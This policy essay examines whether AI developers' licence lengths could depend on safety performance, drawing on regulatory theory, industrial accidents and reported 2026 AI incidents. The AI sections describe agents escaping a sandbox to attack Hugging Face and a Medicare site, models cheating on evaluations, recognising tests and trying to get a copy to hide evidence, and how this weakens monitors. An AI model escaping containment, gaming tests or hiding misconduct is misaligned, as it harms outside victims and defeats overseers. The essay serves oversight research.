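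Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that the regulator arranges its options in a pyramid, starting at the bottom with the cheapest and least coercive measures and moving up only when they fail. At a chemical plant, it might begin with advice, then send a warning letter, then impose a fine, and finally prosecute, suspend the licence or revoke it. Companies that know the regulator can escalate have more reason to cooperate early. Braithwaite also argues for giving third parties a role, because a regulator that deals only with business is vulnerable to capture and corruption.

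A short licence could fill the gap in this pyramid between a fine and revocation. Revocation is out of proportion to forty late valve tests, and a fine may be too small for a large company to notice. Cutting the next term from five years to two would be more serious than a fine but would leave the plant open. It would also warn the company that closure could be next.

The theory gives less support to longer licences for good performers. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets. A company in a competitive market usually has to beat its rivals to earn more, but one seeking a reward from a regulator may find it easier to game the system or lobby officials, since the regulator has no rivals. The paper concludes that punishment is more useful than reward in securing compliance. Braithwaite later added a second pyramid, of supports,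 in which regulators encourage industry leaders to raise their standards and then bring the laggards up to those standards. Such support need not include less frequent scrutiny.

Braithwaite cites later research as evidence for the approach, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and more than 100 working papers on tax, many of them qualitative. This research is about a broad style of enforcement. Even if that style works, adjusting the length of licences might not.

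### What happened when the EPA treated repeat polluters more harshly

The best evidence on escalating enforcement comes from air pollution in the United States. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery where, in 2011, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a "high priority violator", a status for plants with serious or repeated violations. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine because of that status. The company then made two investments in pollution control, and the refinery lost the status in 2013.

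Blundell and colleagues assembled records on 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. Regulators inspected compliant plants in about 8 per cent of quarters, ordinary violators in 23 per cent and high priority violators in 40 per cent. Average fines per quarter were $40 for compliant plants, $610 for ordinary violators and $8,050 for high priority violators. Ordinary violators made large investments in pollution control in about 5 per cent of quarters, compared with 17.5 per cent for high priority violators.

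These averages cannot show that escalation caused the investment, because the worst plants have more to fix. The researchers built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing now against future fines, inspections and the burden of its status. They estimated those costs from the plants' decisions and calculated the effects of different rules. In one version of the model, an investment was as costly to a plant as a fine of about $480,000. Being a high priority violator cost it the equivalent of $10,900 a quarter on top of the fines and inspections, possibly because the status damaged its reputation.

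Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that without escalating penalties, pollution damages would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same, and that regulators would have to raise fines by 519 per cent to keep damages at their existing level. Escalation reduces the fines needed because it lets plants correct a first violation cheaply and reserves heavy penalties for those that do not.

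The benefit depends heavily on how much plants differ. In the working paper's model, when every plant had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damages by only about 21 per cent. When costs varied, the share of plants with high priority status rose from 1.3 to 30 per cent, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Raymond saw differences between firms as a problem for Harrington's result, but here they made escalation more valuable, probably because plants with cheap repairs invest early while those with expensive repairs wait until the penalties become severe.

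Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced estimated damages by less than 3 per cent. A regulator that already treats repeat offenders more strictly might therefore gain little by making the difference larger.

The study is not an experiment, and its results depend on assumptions about how plants make decisions, such as that they correctly anticipate how regulators will act. It also holds inspection policies fixed while changing the fines, and detailed pollution data were missing for most of the period. Still, the finding supports making the consequences of a violation depend on a firm's record.

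The EPA evidence gives less support to making licence length depend on a company's record. The EPA increased fines and scrutiny soon after a violation and ended them once the plant had fixed all its violations. A short licence would usually begin only at the next renewal, perhaps years later. The EPA could also find air pollution violations by inspecting a plant, whereas a regulator concerned with rare disasters has far fewer clear failures to act on.

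### Direct studies of licence length

The closest studies of licence length and accidents concern drivers. *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* (Tefft, 2014) compared 46 American states from 1986 to 2011. Drivers had to renew their licences every one to 12 years, depending on state, year and age. Tefft examined how fatal crash rates among older drivers changed after a state altered its renewal rules, using drivers aged 40 to 54 as a comparison group.

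More frequent renewal did not significantly reduce fatal crashes in any age group. Among drivers aged 85 and over, each year cut from the renewal period was associated with about 5 per cent fewer fatal crashes, but this difference could have been due to chance. Requiring those drivers to renew in person was associated with a 31 per cent reduction. In states that did not require in-person renewal, a vision test was associated with a 36 per cent reduction. Tefft could not tell whether officials had stopped unsafe drivers from renewing or whether some people had given up driving to avoid the process.

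*Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat more evidence for frequent checks. The study covered 13 states from 2000 to 2019, seven of which relaxed their rules during that period. In five of those states, longer gaps between in-person renewals were associated with an 18 per cent higher injury rate among drivers aged 75 and over. The plausible range was from no increase to a 39 per cent increase, and most of the other results were not statistically significant. The study also used a measure that combined licence length with how often drivers had to appear in person, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

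Tefft's results suggest that what officials check at renewal matters at least as much as how often they check. Hamann and colleagues could not test this because rules on vision, knowledge and road tests varied too little among the states they studied. Older drivers are also only loosely comparable to companies. Renewal works partly by detecting changes that drivers cannot prevent, such as declining eyesight, whereas conditional tenure is mainly meant to change how a company chooses to behave.

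Regulators give short licences to the sites that worry them, and a study of companies would have to account for this. If Victorian chemical plants on three-year licences had more accidents than those on five-year licences, the short terms might still have prevented some. A fairer test would follow similar sites after a government changed every site's term regardless of its record, as long as it did not change inspections at the same time.

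## Can a clean record show that an AI developer is safe?

A few years without a disaster hardly help a regulator tell whether a developer is careful or merely lucky. A regulator can learn more from smaller failures, which happen more often, but in 2026 some went unnoticed for weeks, even by the companies whose models had caused them.

### What zero catastrophes can prove

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. If none of n patients has had a complication, the surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one is at most about 3/n. The statistician Hanley described this shortcut, called the rule of three, in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon.

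The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Let p be the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe in a given year. Suppose that p is the same for every developer and every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n developer-years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

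(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Four developers that each operate for five years without a catastrophe have 20 clean developer-years between them. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 15 per cent on each developer's annual chance of a catastrophe, and the exact formula gives about 14. The true chance may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a figure that high. Supporting a claim that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean developer-years, or 600 years for five developers. The limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration would require 30 million developer-years.

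Clean records are just as poor a way to compare companies. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. Over a five-year licence, the careless developer has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99.5 per cent chance. If a regulator initially thought a company was equally likely to be careless or careful, five clean years would lower its estimate of the chance that the company is careless from 50 per cent to 49 per cent.

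If the regulator renewed every clean licence, the company would have little reason to take care. With these chances of renewal and the same discount factor of 0.9, a company on five-year terms in the Eastmere model would spend at most about 6 per cent of its profit on care to protect its licence, compared with up to 32 per cent in the original example.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on the upper limit alone. They recommend combining the zero with everything else people know about the risk, and warn that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar point about comparisons. A developer with two clean years has an exact upper limit of 78 per cent a year, and one with ten clean years has a limit of 26 per cent. These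 limits differ only because the second record is longer, and the first developer may be just as safe.

This objection is sound, and a licensing office should use whatever other evidence it has. But experts disagree widely about how dangerous frontier AI is. If one expert initially puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another at one in a million, they will still disagree almost as much after a few clean years.

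Even the upper limits assume that p stays constant. A developer's older models could not have caused some of the disasters that now worry regulators, so the years it spent running them are poor evidence about its current ones. If three developers have each spent six months running models that can break into computer networks without human help, they have 1.5 relevant developer-years between them, and the upper limit is about 86 per cent a year. The years are also not independent, because developers hire from one another and use similar training methods and software, so one flaw could affect them all. Nor can a developer's old record show whether better safeguards have since made it safer.

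### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The losses exceeded $1.5 billion, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Workers restarting part of the refinery had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Sixteen minutes before the explosion the liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off.

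BP had relied on the refinery's low injury rate as a sign of safety. Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and similar accidents. A company can reduce these with better boots and handrails without making a tower any less likely to overflow. If BP had needed a licence whose length depended on injuries, it would have had a good case for a long one.

The regulator had made a similar mistake. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the board found the federal workplace safety agency had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which reduced its attention to other hazards. There had been relevant warnings. The CSB's report lists earlier incidents involving the same stack and earlier trouble in the tower during restarts.

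In 2007 the CSB called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety. Three years later the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. According to EHS Today, the CSB found that BP and its drilling contractor had again concentrated on worker injuries rather than the dangers of the drilling process, and one investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. But companies can learn to measure the right things. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* lists developing and tracking safety indicators among the advances since 2005.

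### Green scores at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had spotless official scores while acid from leaking coolant was corroding the lid of its reactor. During a shutdown in March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple, where the acid had gone through about six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining and the back-up systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency.

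GAO checked the plant's scores under the Reactor Oversight Process, the colour-coded system that the NRC adopted in April 2000. From then until the discovery, the plant received only green ratings. One of the indicators measured coolant leaks, which were destroying the lid. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, that indicator stayed green because the plant was allowed to lose up to one gallon a minute from unidentified leaks, and the indicator changed colour only at half that limit.

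In the mid-1990s the plant leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. The leak briefly reached 0.8 gallons a minute before a repair in 1999, mainly because of a faulty valve. That would have turned the indicator white, but the NRC had not yet introduced the system. After the repair the plant still leaked 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up to four times the old level but well inside the green range. A regulator that compared the leak with the plant's earlier rate instead of a fixed limit would have had a warning.

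Inspectors also had evidence that no indicator measured. Staff had seldom needed to clean the plant's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Rust particles kept clogging the radiation monitors. A company official said he had shown an inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The NRC's task force concluded that the inspectors based at the plant had most, if not all, of the information they needed to identify the leak, but nobody had connected it.

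The plant's reputation made this less likely. GAO found that the NRC carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it regarded the operator as a good performer. A licensing office that rewarded good scores with both a long licence and lighter supervision could easily weaken its own oversight in the same way.

### Near misses and other early signs

Regulators can learn more from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard held or someone was lucky. A developer that would cause one catastrophe a century might have a dozen near misses a year, enough for a regulator to see a trend. But near misses are useful only if they share causes with the disaster the regulator wants to prevent, and the cuts and falls at Texas City had different causes from the explosion there.

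For AI developers, an obvious equivalent is the behaviour of agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent that reaches the internet from a supposedly closed test environment may do no harm, but it has passed through a barrier that the developer relies on. The table lists this and four other candidate measures.

| Measure | Type | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
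|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by agents, per million runs | Near miss, so mainly leading | How often agents exceed their instructions and get past controls | Better monitoring raises the count |
| Security breaches | Lagging | Failures that have already harmed the developer or others | Undiscovered breaches count as zero |
| Time to detect | Leading | How well the developer monitors its systems | Undiscovered incidents have no detection time |
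| Time to report | Leading | How quickly managers tell victims and officials | A developer can claim that it is still checking the facts |
| Time to repair | Leading | How quickly staff fix a known weakness | A quick repair may leave the underlying problem in place |

The time a developer takes to detect, report and repair past incidents is a leading indicator of a larger disaster, because it measures the condition of the safeguards that would have to contain one. A regulator would need to count unauthorised actions per run, since a company that runs a billion agents will see more of them than one that runs a million. The Davis-Besse case also suggests comparing each developer with its own past, though new models and new tests make that harder than it is for a reactor.

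### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, is the best-documented test of these measures. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident back to May 2026, when agents in training began using Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, to leave notes for one another. By 26 May some had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time an internal team noticed the notes and the internet access.

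On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. The staff on duty traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took Artifactory offline that day, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

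The next day agents got out through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the attack with the testing organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after a further alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

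A regulator would have formed quite different impressions of OpenAI depending on the measure it used. OpenAI reported the attack within a day of detecting its own part in it, but detection took about nine days, and by then the victim had already gone public. Its time to repair would have looked excellent on 7 July, when it had dealt with a serious compromise in two days, but the repair did not contain the agents. The unauthorised actions were the best warning, because staff had seen them about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

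OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that its models had cheated increasingly often during the training runs that preceded the attack. In one case an agent copied a hidden answer and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. A regulator that tracked the rate of cheating during training might have seen the danger even earlier, but OpenAI reconstructed much of this pattern only afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

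OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that the model that caused most of the damage was an internal prototype it never meant to release. A safety record that covered only public products would have left that model out.

### What a regulator would have known at renewal

Other incidents became public after the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

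News of the Australian case took the longest to reach the people affected. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved data the government had not made public, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

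OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company waited another 29 days before it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for tips from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Suppose a regulator had to decide on both companies' licences at the end of one of these months:

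| Renewal date | Incidents on the public record | What OpenAI knew but had not made public | What remained undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | None of the three cases | The agents' notes, the forbidden internet access and the 27 June alert | The Medicare breach |
| 31 July | Hugging Face and the Anthropic breaches | Details of the warnings in May and June | The Medicare breach, as far as the documents show |
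| 31 August | The same, plus OpenAI's account of the early warnings | The Medicare breach | Any incidents that later searches might find |
| 30 September | All three cases | Possibly other incidents still under review | Any incidents that later searches might find |

At the end of June, a regulator that relied on public information would have seen nothing wrong at OpenAI. A regulator with access to the company's security alerts could have asked why the hacking test was still running, but would still have missed the Medicare breach because the company had not yet found it. Anthropic's tests had also begun to go wrong by then, but it is not clear when the company realised.

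By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and a version of that model took part in the Hugging Face attack three days later. OpenAI had found on 5 July that agents had taken control of Artifactory, but it is unclear whether officials knew. The approval may still have been reasonable, since the prototype did most of the damage and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. Even so, officials deciding whether to trust the company would have wanted to know about the finding.

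A licensing decision made soon after an incident also has to rely on facts that may change. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its public account several times. The company added details on 27 July, corrected the stated length of the attack and later withdrew a mistaken suggestion about who ran some of the software involved. In such cases, a licensing office could grant a short provisional extension until investigators had finished.

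### The reward for not looking

If incidents shorten a licence, a developer can protect its licence by hiding them. Not looking for incidents works even better, because the developer then knows of none to hide.

OpenAI has found more incidents partly because it has spent heavily on searching for them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search was costing more than $500,000 a day. The company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was also reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A developer that didn't spend this money would find fewer incidents, and a regulator that only counted incidents would give it a longer licence.

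Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. That is reassuring only to the extent that outsiders can check how thoroughly it looked.

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how large the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be. Let R be what a company loses by reporting an incident, for instance through a shorter licence. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the incident with probability s, and the company then loses R plus an extra penalty F for concealment. Reporting is the cheaper choice if:

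R ≤ s(R + F), which gives F ≥ R(1 − s)/s

If reporting costs $10 million and outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the extra penalty must be at least $40 million, or $190 million if they discover only one in twenty. The lower rate may be more realistic for some breaches. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

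A legislature could raise F with heavy fines, and raise s by protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to keep their records. But fines for concealment don't punish a company that never looked for problems, and may even discourage it from looking. Staff can face similar incentives. GAO found that workers at Davis-Besse did not always log equipment problems, because whoever found a problem often had to fix it.

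The remaining option is to lower R, and aviation has done this for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had not reached the pilots who died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting scheme, then handed it to NASA because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them.

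NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. After Denmark gave its air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, reports rose from at most a few dozen a year to several hundred. Protection therefore seems to produce more reports, but it is much harder to prove how many accidents they have prevented. Since reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the totals to rank airlines by safety.

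The FAA also offers leniency to airlines that disclose and correct their own violations, which is closer to what a licence holder would need. That scheme went wrong in 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft but kept flying them for days with an FAA official's knowledge. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Leniency for disclosure works only if the regulator makes sure that the company has dealt with the danger.

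An AI licensing office could adopt the same basic arrangement. It would shorten a developer's licence for a near miss that the developer hid or that happened again for the same reason, but not for one that the developer found, reported within a few days and fixed. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the 27 June alert without shortening its licence, and a regulator might have told it to stop the test two weeks before the attack. Its 29 days of silence about Medicare would have counted against it. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner.

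OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. But neither holds a licence that a report could shorten, and they might be less candid if they did.

The regulator could also give a longer licence to a developer that finds its own failures than to one that learns of them from its victims. But a company might then report trivial incidents to earn the longer licence. Unannounced drills would be harder to exploit and, unlike a count of real incidents, would reveal whether a company had stopped looking for failures. The regulator would arrange for an agent to take a harmless but forbidden action inside the developer's network, then time how long the staff took to notice, report and stop it.

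## Can tests and audits measure an AI developer's safety?

Outside inspectors can check much of how an AI developer runs its safety work, such as who has access to its models and how fast it can shut them down. They cannot yet measure how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. A regulator that based the length of licences on safety performance would therefore mostly reward good management, without being able to confirm that it keeps the models safe.

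### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A regulator would need different evidence to verify each of three things: what a model can do, how it will behave, and whether the company's safeguards and management work.

The main evidence about capability comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in software, then compare its results with those of human experts.

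A model's behaviour is separate from its capability, because a model that could break into a network may never try, while a weaker one may try constantly. Researchers call a model aligned if it does what people intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment.

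Inspectors can examine networks, read records, interview staff and run drills to assess safeguards and management. This evidence is closest to what WorkSafe Victoria collects at chemical plants.

A regulator can learn how well a developer controls its risks mainly from its models' behaviour and its safeguards. A high capability score shows how much harm a failure could do, and a careful company may well build the most capable model. Shortening licences for high capability scores would penalise companies for the size of the hazard, whatever they did to control it.

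### One model, three results

Capability should be the easiest of these to measure. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gives models software tasks and compares their results with the time each task takes a skilled person. A model with a "50 per cent time horizon" of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

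| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting range runs from less than two days of human work to more than five years. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

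If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring but not under either alternative. None of the methods is clearly right. A model may cheat on a task that it could have solved honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, but a regulator worried about hacking might care more about the skill of finding a hidden answer than about the task itself.

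METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This judgement seems reasonable, but a licensing decision based on it would depend partly on the licence holder's own figures.

A simpler measure would have problems too. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on capability based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

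### When a model recognises a test

If the managers of Eastmere, the imaginary chlorine plant, knew the date of the next inspection, they could reconnect the gas alarm the day before. AI testers face a similar problem when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Such awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because of it.

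An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be well behaved or badly behaved. A well-behaved model always passes the test. A badly behaved one passes if it recognises the test, and has only a 20 per cent chance of passing if it does not. Let a be the chance that it recognises the test. Its overall chance of passing is then:

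a + 0.2(1 − a)

If the badly behaved model never detects the test, it passes 20 per cent of the time, so a pass lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model is badly behaved from 50 to 17 per cent. If it detects the test nine times in ten, it passes 92 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 48 per cent.

Running more tests might help, but tests from the same team tend to look alike, so a model that recognises one may recognise nearly all of them. If the model's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others, it would fail at least one of 50 more than 98 per cent of the time.

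Failing a test is much stronger evidence than passing one, because in this example only a badly behaved model ever fails. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also tended to continue tasks without asking the user's permission.

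Passing a safety evaluation can prove little about how a model will behave in use, as another OpenAI model shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The new evaluations should catch the same failures in later models, but those models may fail in other ways.

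In guidelines published that September, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A regulator could require the same. But testers often learn that a model has recognised a test only because the model writes it down.

### Reading a model's reasoning

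Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Staff and automated monitors can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. For example, a model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to.

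OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the evidence it provides may weaken just as regulators need it more. A developer can also spoil this evidence by accident. If it penalises a model in training for writing down a bad intention in its chain of thought, the model may keep the intention and learn not to write it down. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought.

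METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misconduct, including an attempt to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and had told METR. This suggested that the company would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

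A falling rate of detected misconduct could mean that a developer's models have improved or that they hide more, and METR says that testing before release cannot determine which. If a licensing office gave longer licences for a lower rate, it would give developers a reason to train away the visible signs of misconduct.

### A safety case from claim to evidence

A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways already require one before they grant a licence, as Buhl and colleagues point out. Their sketch for AI uses an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Applied to the danger that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, the argument might go as follows:

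1. The developer lists the ways its model could contribute to mass deaths, including this one. The evidence is a report on the risks that outsiders have checked.
2. The developer sets a red line, a level of ability that the model must not reach. The evidence is the advice of named experts.
3. The developer claims that the model falls short of the red line. The evidence is a set of evaluation results, along with a report from outside testers who tried to get more out of the model.
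4. The developer claims that the model will stay below the line as people find better ways to use it. The evidence is a forecast from past trends, with a margin for error.

The developer would repeat steps 2 to 4 for every danger on the list, then conclude that the model stays within the sketch's limit of one in ten million a year.

The evidence is far too weak to support a figure of one in ten million. If each of the four steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 81 per cent. A mistake in any step would leave the developer with no basis for the figure, though it would not make a disaster likely. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broader objectives, such as showing that a model poses no unacceptable risk. These are easier to meet but leave more to the regulator's judgement.

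The inability argument also fails once a model is capable enough. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were reaching the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The developer of such a model has to argue that safeguards would prevent harm, that the model would reliably refrain from causing harm, or that other AI systems have verified the model. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods could support any of these claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

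Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical situation where the developer cannot rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, or that the model could deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring. A low test score would then be weak evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe, so the safety case would have to rest on something else.

It can even be hard to say what a safety case should cover. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then usually argue that it is safe under stated conditions and in its intended use. That works well for Eastmere's chlorine tank, but the boundary is much less obvious for an AI agent that can use other people's software. A safety case for OpenAI's agents that left out Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages,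 would have missed their first route to the internet.

### Safety cases for training

Most early work on safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues', focused on whether to deploy a model. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test, before any such decision. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

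OpenAI's guidelines cover both management and technical safeguards such as containment, monitoring and reviews of the training data. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run, and staff would record their objections in advance. The documentation would list the remaining risks, and the company would investigate any incidents and publish its findings. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

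thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that carrying out every item would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known risks, however long, can leave out the one that matters. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. For a licensing office this would be a valuable change, because it would turn many near misses into records that inspectors could read.

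A more basic objection, made in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects dangerous development to carry on with a stamp of approval, and fears that regulators might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A safety case for deploying one model can also overlook other dangers, such as the theft of research that would let someone else build a dangerous model.

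Buhl and colleagues agree that nobody can yet reliably assure the safety of such models. But rather than abandon safety cases, they would keep those models off the market until someone can write an adequate one. They also think that companies will develop better methods only by trying to write safety cases, and that regulators should not rely on the early attempts. The disagreement is largely about whether a regulator would reject a weak case from a powerful company. Westover would rather limit the pace of AI research directly, for instance by capping how much computing power companies use for it, so that nobody has to judge a safety argument first.

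### What auditors can check now

Auditors can assess the controls around a model more reliably. OpenAI says in its November post that it trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also says its new "control room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The table shows how an auditor could check these claims and two of the practices in the September guidelines.

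| What a developer might claim | A possible check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training cannot reach the internet | Try to connect from inside the training network | Routes that neither staff nor auditors have thought of |
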